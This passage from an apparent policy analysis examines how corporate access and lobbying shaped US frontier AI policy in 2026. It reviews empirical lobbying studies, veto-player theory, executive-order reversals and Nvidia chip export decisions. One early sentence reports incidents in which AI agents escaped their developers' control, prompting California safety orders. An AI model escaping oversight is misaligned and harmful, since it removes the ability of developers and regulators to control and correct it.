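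California has also returned to some of the ideas it dropped. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and from 2029 AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from checking companies' compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them as a California-only regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

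Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, following a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could withdraw the order.

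## What studies of lobbying measure about access

Comparing the two texts of New York's RAISE Act does not show what Governor Hochul would have signed if no company had been able to reach her. Researchers who study lobbying have the same problem, and they try to solve it by comparing people who are alike except that only some have access, or by following one person who suddenly gains or loses it. Most of their results concern Congress, professional lobbyists and large listed companies, so they cannot settle any single case from 2026. The results do give a rough idea of how much access is usually worth and what people get when they pay for it.

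### Getting a meeting

Counting who gets meetings can overstate the effect of donations. Politicians like to meet people they agree with, and people donate to politicians they agree with, so donors would get more meetings even if money made no difference. Studies can also miss a real effect if donors give mainly to undecided politicians, because firm allies support the same cause without receiving anything. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) cite a review which found that more than three quarters of the research on the influence of campaign money was inconclusive or suggested the opposite effect.

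They avoided both errors with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of the House of Representatives to back a bill banning a chemical. It chose 191 representatives from one party who had not yet backed it. In each district it found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend, then emailed the representative's office to ask for a half-hour meeting.

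The experimenters sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts. One office in each group, chosen at random, received an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors." The other two received the same email with "local constituents" in place of those words. All the visitors were donors, so only the description differed. The table gives the share of offices that offered a meeting with someone at least as senior as the person named.

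| Most senior person offered | Visitors described as constituents (127 offices) | Visitors described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met far more senior people. The fivefold difference at the level of chief of staff is based on eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with the representatives themselves, where that probability is 7 percent.

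The experiment does not show why the offices behaved this way. Staff may have hoped for donations, or they may have taken the word "donor" as a sign that the visitors were well informed or cared a lot. The email did not mention whom the visitors had given to, or how much. Kalla and Broockman think that people who give a politician large cheques and get to know them personally probably gain at least as much as these visitors did. The experiment also cannot show an effect on policy. Nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion from each group, and the House never voted on it.

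By contrast, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, found no evidence that donors had better access in an experiment on how local governments in five large states handled requests for public records. This does not rule out an effect, and the tasks in the two experiments were also very different. Records requests follow a procedure set by law and don't compete for a senior official's time, whereas meetings with a chief of staff are scarce and the office can grant them to anyone it likes. The two experiments suggest that preferential treatment is more likely where officials have discretion, although they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

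### Relationships or information

How a person uses a meeting with an official matters more than getting one. The person may bring information the official lacks, as Amazon's chief executive did when he reported a flaw in Anthropic's model, and private access could then improve decisions. But the official may instead listen mainly because of who is speaking, which puts people with equally good information and no contacts at a disadvantage.

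The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff are usually cited for a benign view of lobbying. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) summarises their argument that politicians have too little time and staff to pursue everything they care about, and that lobbyists give expertise and practical help to those who already share their aims. Lobbying is then a kind of subsidy that lets an ally do more without changing the ally's mind. If this is right, lobbyists will mostly meet their allies, and a record of those meetings is not evidence that anyone bought a decision. On this view, David Sacks's call in May gave President Trump arguments for something he was already inclined to do.

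A subsidy can still change policy. Egerod and McCrain note that a lobbyist who knows more than the politician can steer the result away from what the politician would have chosen with full information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a similar concern about technology. Lawmakers who know they don't understand AI ask for help from people who do, and many of those people work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. The article warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulators to bend the rules in its favour. Its argument is about incentives, and it does not measure how often capture happens.

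#### When the senator leaves

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tests the claim, often made by lobbyists, that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure. The study tracks the revenue that lobbyists who once worked for a member of Congress reported in disclosure filings. When the former boss leaves office, the lobbyist knows just as much as before, but the contact no longer has a vote. If clients pay only for knowledge, revenue should stay about the same.

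Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate, and it was larger if the politician had been more powerful. In a 2010 column on an earlier draft of the study, which put the loss at just over 20 percent, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues valued it at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and reported that it lasted at least three years. They considered whether weak staff might attach themselves to politicians already in decline. Revenue would then have been falling before the senator left, so the sudden drop at departure counts against this explanation.

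This design separates a lobbyist's contacts from general expertise, but not from a former aide's knowledge of how a particular senator thinks, which also loses its value when that senator leaves office. The study also measures what clients pay, and they could be paying for meetings that get them nothing. Draca (2012), in *The revolving door*, acknowledges that the researchers had no direct evidence that clients benefit. He thinks they probably do, because companies and interest groups are so eager to hire people who used to work for powerful politicians.

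#### When the politician changes committees

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tested both explanations on the whole federal lobbying industry, using filings from 1999 to 2008 that name about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, measured in dollars, concerned the same issue in every year the lobbyist was active.

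Bertrand and colleagues tested whether lobbyists follow politicians who move to a new committee. Suppose a health lobbyist's contact moves from a health committee to a defence committee. The lobbyist should keep working on health if their main asset is expertise, but start working on defence if it is the contact. The researchers counted the issues that were new to both the politician and the lobbyist after such a move. The average pair had 0.16 of them, and pairs with an earlier connection had 17 to 77 percent more, depending on which other differences the researchers controlled for. Lobbyists followed politicians of their own party, but the researchers found no sign that they followed politicians of the other party.

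Information matters as well, and there is another test for it. A politician who hears from one biased expert has to guess how much the expert is exaggerating. Hearing from experts on both sides tells the politician more, because each expert knows the other may expose an exaggeration. A politician who wants information should therefore be more willing to deal with opponents if they are experts, while one who only trades favours has no obvious reason to make that distinction. About 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician came from the opposing party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists.

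Politicians seem to look for expertise, but the lobbyists who best fit that pattern, specialists from the opposing party, made up only 7.6 percent of the lobbyists connected to an average politician. Non-specialists from the politician's own party, who were the most likely to follow a politician to new subjects, made up 59.1 percent.

The researchers then compared the payments clients reported in each filing, which averaged $63,200. Among filings with similar issues, years and numbers of lobbyists, clients paid 3 to 5 percent more if the team included a relevant specialist, and 8 to 10 percent more if someone on the team had a connection to a politician who worked on the issue. The researchers estimated that this connection was worth more than $116,000 a year for a busy lobbyist. Lobbyists linked to a party earned more while that party was in power, but specialists did not earn more when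 Congress became busy with their subject.

Clients may pay more for contacts than for expertise because fewer lobbyists have contacts, even if the two are equally useful. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that contacts are indeed scarcer. However, they measure contacts by lobbyists' donations to politicians and expertise by years of work on one subject. A lobbyist can know a politician well without donating, and someone who works on one subject for years is not necessarily an expert in it.

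#### When a lobbyist joins the government

Egerod and McCrain studied the opposite move, from lobbying into government. They identified 815 lobbyists from 412 lobbying firms who took government jobs between 2001 and 2020, 610 of them in Congress and 205 in federal agencies. They compared each firm that lost a lobbyist to government with similar firms that did not. The firm's revenue rose by 36 percent, or about $320,000 a year, even though it had lost an experienced employee.

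The firms earned more from their existing clients but did not gain more clients, which suggests they were selling the new connection as an extra service. More than 35 percent of the lobbyists who went into government later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of those returned to their old firm. Another explanation is that a party's victory may both lead to government jobs for staff at firms close to it and raise demand for those firms' services. The researchers tried to address this by matching firms on size and history and by separately examining hiring after a surprise election result, but matching can only account for differences that appear in the data.

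Together, these three studies make it hard to believe that lobbyists sell only knowledge of policy. They are compatible with a milder version of the subsidy view, in which an official may need to trust the messenger before using any information. Egerod and McCrain favour that reading, arguing that contacts are valuable because they make it easier to establish trust, after which the lobbyist can provide real expertise. But this trust is between particular people, so an accurate report from a stranger may go unread, and a client that relies on one official loses part of what it paid for when that official leaves.

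### Meetings at the White House

Most of this research is about Congress, but the president and the executive departments made Washington's 2026 decisions on frontier AI safety. Evidence on what clients pay for connections to the executive branch is mixed. Egerod and McCrain found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by about 20 percent when one of its lobbyists joined an agency, half the increase for a job in Congress. But in Bertrand and colleagues' data, White House experience commanded the largest premium of any political background. The two results are compatible if clients care more about the few people close to the president than about agencies in general.

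Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, searched the visitor logs that the Obama White House released for senior executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. They found 2,401 meetings with federal officials between 2009 and 2015, and tested whether the companies' share prices did better than expected around those meetings.

#### How an event study works

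A share price can rise after a meeting because the whole market rose. An event study removes the market's effect by using earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and from this calculates the return to expect each day. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

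The table uses invented numbers for a company whose shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market.

| Day | Market | Expected return (1.2 × market) | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Meeting | −1.0% | −1.2% | −0.8% | +0.4% |
| After the meeting | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.0% | −0.2% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.3 percent. The shares fell on the day of the meeting, but by less than they normally would in such a weak market, so that day's abnormal return was positive.

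A 0.3 percent change in one company's share price is meaningless, because share prices move for many reasons unrelated to a meeting. Suppose those reasons typically move the price 2 percent up or down each day. If the days are independent, the typical movement over 12 days is 2 × √12, or about 7 percent, which would hide an effect this small. Averaging over many meetings cancels most of this noise. With 2,401 independent meetings, the typical error in the average falls to 7 ÷ √2,401, or about 0.14 percent, so an average effect of 0.4 percent would stand out. Real meetings are not fully independent, since several companies may visit in the same week, so the true error is somewhat larger.

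#### What Brown and Huang found

Brown and Huang measured companies' cumulative abnormal returns from one day before each meeting to ten days after it. The average return was 0.38 percent, which would be $190 million for a company worth $50 billion. It was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 percent for the others.

Executives do not choose their meeting dates at random. A company might visit the White House when it is about to win a contract anyway, and its shares would rise even if nobody in the meeting said anything useful. Brown and Huang have some evidence against this explanation. In a 2017 brief on an earlier version of the paper, they reported no significant gain in share prices around visits that were scheduled and then cancelled. A company with good news on the way should have gained whether or not the visit took place,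 unless the same news caused the cancellation. The gains also came mainly from meetings with the president and top aides.

Investors usually could not see the logs until months after a visit, so prices could move within ten days only if investors learned of the meeting in some other way or its benefits were already becoming visible. The researchers therefore also looked at the days around the release of the logs. Share prices rose then too, especially when the press had not covered the visit, which suggests that investors saw the visit itself as valuable news.

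Donald Trump's victory in 2016 provided a further test, because it suddenly made contacts in the Obama administration less useful. Over the next three days, shares of companies that had access to the administration did about 0.70 percent worse than those of otherwise similar companies. The comparison controlled for donations, lobbying and government contracts. But some of these companies may have had access because their business depended on Democratic policies, in which case investors would have been reacting to the expected change in policy as well as to the lost contacts.

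Brown and Huang also looked for the source of the gains. After the meetings, companies received more government contracts than similar companies without access. They also seemed to receive more favourable treatment from regulators, but this result is less solid because the researchers judged it from the tone of news about regulation, which can become friendlier without any change in the rules.

Nobody could repeat this study for 2026, because the Trump White House does not release its visitor logs. Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. Amazon did, but any change in its share price would have combined the effects of its conflicting interests in the shutdown, and the effect of a single event would have been indistinguishable from ordinary price movements.

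### What AI companies put on the public record

If companies influence AI policy mainly by supplying information, some of that information should appear in public comments to agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They excluded very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against comments they had coded by hand.

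Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they cited less than every other group except individuals. The researchers' estimates imply that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with more than nine for one from a civil society group or a university. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the rate of business comments.

Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make the informal case while their associations make the formal one. A simple comparison between "industry" and everyone else would therefore exaggerate the gap.

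Companies did not rely on their own material more than other commenters did, though the researchers had also expected this. Just 38 commenters produced 55 percent of all self-citations, and they included civil society groups, universities and trade associations as well as companies. However, 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

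These results weaken one common account of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They do less to weaken the view that companies know things officials need. A developer can describe how its own model failed a test without citing anything, and this may be more useful than ten references to published papers. Citation counts also don't measure whether the citations were accurate or relevant. A company with useful but embarrassing information might prefer to give it to an official in private. Tran and colleagues point out that companies have large advantages over other groups in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress, none of which the study's data cover.

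Regulators seem to value evidence in public comments. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who preferred comments containing data and technical recommendations. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited a comment only to reject it, especially if it came from a well-funded group. The study's proposed explanation is that agencies do this partly to protect themselves in court.

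Other research cited in the review has found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, though early studies found little sign of this. If businesses do have more influence while offering less documented evidence, something other than the evidence must be helping them. But those studies cover rules on many subjects, and Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment about AI changed a decision.

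### Why the results do not transfer directly to safety

Brown and Huang's figures measure gains to shareholders. A company can gain from a meeting in ways that don't affect safety, such as winning a contract to supply office software. It can also gain from a decision that makes the public safer, such as the adoption of a testing standard that it already meets and its rivals do not. A rise in its share price would not show which of these had happened, or whether officials had instead dropped a necessary safeguard. Lobbying revenue is an even less direct measure of safety outcomes, because it depends on what clients hope to get.

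Bombardini and Trebbi conclude in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field, that researchers still lack a proper way to measure how lobbying affects which policies governments choose, and cannot say how far those policies depart from the public interest. In frontier AI, even a perfect measure of influence would not settle the second question, because experts disagree about which restrictions make people safer. For example, someone who thinks the June controls on Anthropic were unjustified would count a successful call to officials against them as an improvement.

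The people in these studies also differ from those in the AI cases. CREDO's members were trying to get a meeting through a scheduler, whereas Mark Zuckerberg could discuss a proposed regulator with the president by phone. Access may bring far more influence at that level, or it may bring less if everyone with a stake in the decision has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could all reach senior officials in 2026, and they wanted different things. A study that compares connected companies with unconnected ones cannot predict which of several connected companies will prevail.

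For the same reason, the averages should only slightly change anyone's view of a particular case. They make it more plausible that a well-placed caller gained something from a call, but they cannot show that Sacks caused the postponement in May or that Tech:NYC caused Hochul's rewrite. To estimate an effect on safety decisions, a researcher would need a list of proposed measures, including those nobody called about, and a record of who contacted the officials responsible. State legislatures publish their bills, which would supply part of the list, but neither they nor the White House publishes a full record of contacts.

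## Why policy changes more often when it depends on individuals

Lobbying studies estimate what a contact is worth when an official makes a decision. But a safety rule also has to stay in force, because a developer that builds its testing around the rule recovers the cost only over several years. Policy volatility is how often and how far a policy changes, including reversals within one administration. There are good theoretical reasons to expect more volatility under personalised governance, where outcomes depend more on a leader and their circle than on offices and procedures. Most of the evidence, however, comes from other countries and periods, and from subjects other than AI.

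### How many people have to agree

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) uses the term "veto players" for the people or bodies that must agree to a policy change. A new US statute normally has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players or when their preferences are further apart.

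In a simple example, AI rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a licence for every model), and current policy is at 5. A president whose ideal is 3 will accept anything between 1 and 5, because those points are closer to 3 than current policy is. If the president can act alone, policy moves straight to 3. If the House must also agree and its ideal is 4, they can settle only between 3 and 5. If a Senate whose ideal is 7 must agree too, policy cannot change, because the Senate will accept only points between 5 and 9.

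This fits what happened in 2026, when Congress passed no law on frontier models and the president and his departments changed course several times. Tsebelis also gives a European example. In 1987 the member states agreed to decide many questions by a large majority instead of unanimously, so no single government could block a measure. They passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

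Adding an official to the process does not always make policy more stable. In Tsebelis's model, a new veto player makes no difference if their position lies between those of the existing ones. An executive order may pass through half a dozen departments, but the president can dismiss the officials who run them, so those officials rarely have a veto.

In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, the economist Witold Henisz (2000) scored how much political institutions constrain policy change in up to 157 countries between 1960 and 1994. A leader who can act alone scores 0, and one independent legislature raises the score to 2/3. To calculate this figure, Henisz lists the six orders in which the leader, the legislature and the current policy can lie along a line. In two of them, the current policy is in the middle, so the leader and the legislature cannot agree on any change, and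 he scores the constraint as 1. In the other four, both want to move policy in the same direction and could agree on about half of all possible policies, so he scores it as 1/2. The six scores average 2/3. He then adjusts the result for how far one party controls the different branches.

A rise of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the gap between El Salvador and Taiwan, was associated with 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more economic growth a year. Growth is only indirect evidence about volatility, but *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility* (Henisz, 2004) later found that checks and balances also made government spending and revenue less volatile. *Democracy and Policy Stability* found that fiscal and trade policies were more stable in democracies.

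The United States scored 0.83 on Henisz's index in 1990. It would have scored 0.80 even if Congress had been wholly on the president's side, because the index also counts the courts and the states. The national score doesn't describe frontier AI policy well, because officials acted in 2026 through orders, letters and requests that needed no vote in Congress. For those decisions, the United States was much closer to a country whose leader acts alone. The courts could still check officials, but only slowly, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had shown.

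### Leaders who dominate their parties

Tsebelis and Henisz measure how easily policy can change, not how often a leader will want to change it. A president who faced no constraints could keep the same AI policy for eight years. Research on personalism helps explain how often leaders want change, because it examines whether anyone around the leader holds the leader to a position.

*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) scored the leaders of the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 on ten indicators of personalism. Eight concern the leader's history before taking office, such as whether the leader founded the party or had held a post with it. The other two are expert judgements of how far the party serves one person and whether the government portrays the leader as exceptional. Personalism rose over the period and was associated with more populism, more polarisation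 and a higher risk of democratic erosion. CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023), a summary of the group's later book, explains that parties built around one person have neither the incentive nor the capacity to restrain that person.

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz argued that such leaders have no real ties to a party and can therefore change their positions as their interests change. This mechanism is plausible, but the index does not measure how often policy changes, so it cannot be used to test this explanation.

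Donald Trump only partly fits the index. He did not found the Republican Party, and founding a party is one of the most informative indicators. But he had held no public office before he became president, which does fit. The index also ends before his second term. In 2026 some of his allies pushed back on AI, including 60 or more who wrote to him in May asking for compulsory testing. They did not get it, but their letter shows that some people in his party were willing to ask.

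### How long executive orders survive

The best American evidence on reversals concerns executive orders. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live. The method estimates the chance that an order still in force will be revoked in the next period, and how that chance depends on the order itself and the political climate.

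A later study, *Between Two Fires*, found that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31 percent of them. They were less likely to alter an order when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or high public disapproval. New presidents also tend to target their predecessor's orders first. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's.

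*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended Thrower's data to 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked about 75 percent of executive orders, so the usual description of them as easily reversed is only half right. Many of the revocations were housekeeping, as in 1986, when Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, most of them long obsolete. A change of party in the White House tended to trigger reversals, but orders that gave away, moved or committed government property or staff were about 9 percentage points less likely to be reversed. Reversing those orders achieves less, since a later president cannot take back land the government has sold or make published information secret again.

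These studies use American data but cover orders on every subject, and they count only formal changes to an order's text. Ten days after Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on testing models, his commerce secretary imposed far stricter controls on Anthropic by letter. Trump never revoked the order, and the letter would not appear in either data set. Counts of revoked orders therefore understate how much frontier AI policy changed that summer.

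### US policy on frontier models since 2023

Joe Biden signed the first major order on frontier models on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report the training of any model using more than 10^26 computing operations, along with their safety test results, including whether testers could jailbreak the model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Republicans and much of the industry considered the order an overreach, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

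In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order could not do it alone. In Henisz's terms, Trump was trying to weaken a veto player he could not remove.

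The table lists the main decisions about models up to early December 2026. Sales of chips come later.

| Date | Decision | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | New policy |
| January 2025 | Biden's Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models | New policy |
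| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Reversal after a change of party |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops the January export rule | Reversal after a change of party |
| July 2025 | Trump creates a programme to promote exports of American AI | New policy |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | New policy |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump postpones an order on testing models | Reversal within one administration |
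| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order with a shorter testing window | Reversal within one administration |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Reversal within one administration |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request | Disputed; the White House says companies decide |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce lifts the last controls on Anthropic | Reversal within one administration |
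| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | New policy, not binding |

The two reversals after a change of party are weak evidence about personalised governance, because Trump had campaigned against Biden's order and a country that elects a new president should expect new policies. The four reversals within one administration are more relevant, and they all happened within 40 days. There may have been a fifth. If Semafor was right that the White House gave OpenAI a "green light" to pursue state laws in May, officials had privately relaxed the December order for at least one company.

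The June controls also undercut the administration's own export programme by cutting foreigners off from models the programme was supposed to help sell. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers."

New technology explains part of this. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, attributes the shift from a hands-off policy to vetting to the arrival of powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government with excellent procedures might have made the same shift. But Trump dropped an order on 21 May and signed nearly the same text on 2 June, and models did not become much more or less dangerous in between. A fair comparison would also need a similar count for earlier presidents, none of whom faced models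 this capable.

The 2025 reversal made the scramble in 2026 worse. A source told Axios that an agreed way to judge jailbreaks might have made the June export controls unnecessary. Biden's order might not have produced one, but it would have given officials more than two years of test results to work from. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, similarly told Politico that the administration had not hired the experts it needed because it had dismissed the risks.

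### Advisers who came and went

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had designed much of the administration's light-touch approach to AI policy. Sacks stepped down as AI adviser in late March 2026, and as of mid-June Krishnan was preparing to leave by the end of the month. Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, also planned to leave. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was left to argue for that approach inside the White House.

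Influence moved to people who had not worked much on AI. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was not usually involved in the details of AI policy, but she listened to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour for straying from the administration's message on television. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios after Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic.

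Policy became more interventionist after Sacks left, but the timing does not show that his departure was the cause. Anthropic announced Mythos about two weeks after he left, and either event could have had this effect. Sacks also seems to have remained powerful without the job, judging by his call to Trump in May, so turnover among officeholders is an imperfect measure of who has influence. In an administration where policy depended on offices rather than individuals, his successor's view would have counted for more than his.

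Staff changes would matter less if departments had written procedures that a newcomer could follow, which the June order was meant to produce.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and Nvidia makes most of the best ones. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful chips to China, so licensing decisions help determine who can train a frontier model. Nvidia responded to the requirement by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20.

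The Trump administration has changed the rules for these sales several times, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump before most of the changes.

| Date | Decision | Huang's reported contact with Trump |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago a few days earlier |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia it will grant the licences | White House meeting a few days earlier |
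| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to hand over 15 percent of revenue from the licensed sales | White House meeting the same week |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent share | Meeting in Washington that month; Huang also negotiated the share with Trump |
| January 2026 | Commerce publishes a rule allowing case-by-case review of H200 licences | None reported separately |

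The April decision shows that access does not always work. NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang's dinner with Trump, but the government imposed the restriction anyway. It reversed the restriction three months later, as Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. This is the clearest change of direction within one administration in the chip case.

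The H200 decision is harder to classify. Trump loosened a limit he had inherited from Biden, but he had also kept that limit for most of a year. The decision had several possible causes besides Huang. Trump had met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025 and said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Several officials also shared Huang's view that a ban would push China to develop its own chips faster. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents both that argument and the opposing one, that the chips would help China catch up in AI.

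There is much better evidence that Huang affected the price. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent of the H200 proceeds. Huang offered 15 percent, and Trump settled on 25 percent. This account comes from a named participant in an official transcript, which is stronger evidence than exists for most of the calls and dinners of 2026. It also shows that the figure did not come from a formula, so a competitor could not have looked up what its own licence would cost.

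Even so, Huang repeatedly told the lawmakers that he could not recall important details, including details of his communications with the administration. White House lawyers had emailed his team beforehand, saying that Trump did not plan to block his testimony but urging him to be "thoughtful" in his answers.

The formal licensing process continued alongside these conversations, but reportedly under pressure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. If that report is right, those agencies were not veto players, because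 their consent was not necessary.

By November, Commerce had approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A company running 100,000 of them at 40 percent of that rate would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law, in about a month. But approval did not guarantee delivery, and in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government also controlled imports through its own licences. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries but had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them, thought to be up to 100,000 each, outside mainland China.

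Nvidia then changed its own policy on selling to China. Huang resigned in November, amid a scandal over his relationship with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter, but that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. Huang returned 11 days after his resignation, at Trump's behest, and told lawmakers that he still wanted to sell to China. Within one month, the future of these sales had depended on who was running Nvidia, which the president had helped decide.

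### What a rule is worth if it may not last

An invented example shows the cost of this kind of uncertainty. A developer can pay 10 now for a safeguard, such as a secure site where outsiders can test unreleased models. The safeguard returns 4 a year for four years as long as the rule behind it stands, perhaps because the rule makes rivals bear the same cost. If the rule is certain to last, the developer gets back 16. Now suppose officials may reverse the rule each year before that year's return arrives, and a reversed rule never comes back.

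| Year | Chance the rule stands (10% yearly reversal) | Expected return | Chance the rule stands (50% yearly reversal) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.60 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 81% | 3.24 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.92 | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 2.62 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| Total | | 12.38 | | 3.75 |

With a 10 percent yearly chance of reversal, the developer expects a benefit of about 12.4 and should build the site. At 50 percent, it expects 3.75 and would lose 6.25 by building. The break-even point is about 18 percent. A developer may also want the safeguard for its own sake, in which case it needs less benefit from the rule to justify building.

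Presidents have never revoked most executive orders, so the historical risk for a typical one is far below 18 percent a year. The rules for frontier models in mid-2026 were much less secure, and companies could not easily find out how insecure they were. According to PYMNTS, industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated to press the White House for answers in case officials responded with export controls.

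Henisz also describes how people who can secure their returns through politics put money and effort into politics that they would otherwise have put into production. In the example, a trustworthy private assurance that cut one company's risk of reversal from 50 to 10 percent would be worth 8.6 to that company, more than twice what the safeguard would return without the assurance. Volatile policy therefore makes informal access more valuable, and companies without that access have the least reason to invest in safety.

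### When a reversal corrects a mistake

Quick reversals can also be good. If Commerce had needed Congress's consent to lift its controls on Anthropic, the models might have stayed off for months after the company strengthened its safeguards. Tsebelis favours neither stability nor change, and points out that people who dislike the current policy will want it to be easy to change. Henisz accepts that checks can lock in bad policies, and cites German labour law and Brazilian public finances as examples. His growth figures suggest that constraints help on average, but an average across whole economies may not hold for a technology that changes every few months. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, researchers widely assume that a government must give up some ability to adapt in order to keep its promises.

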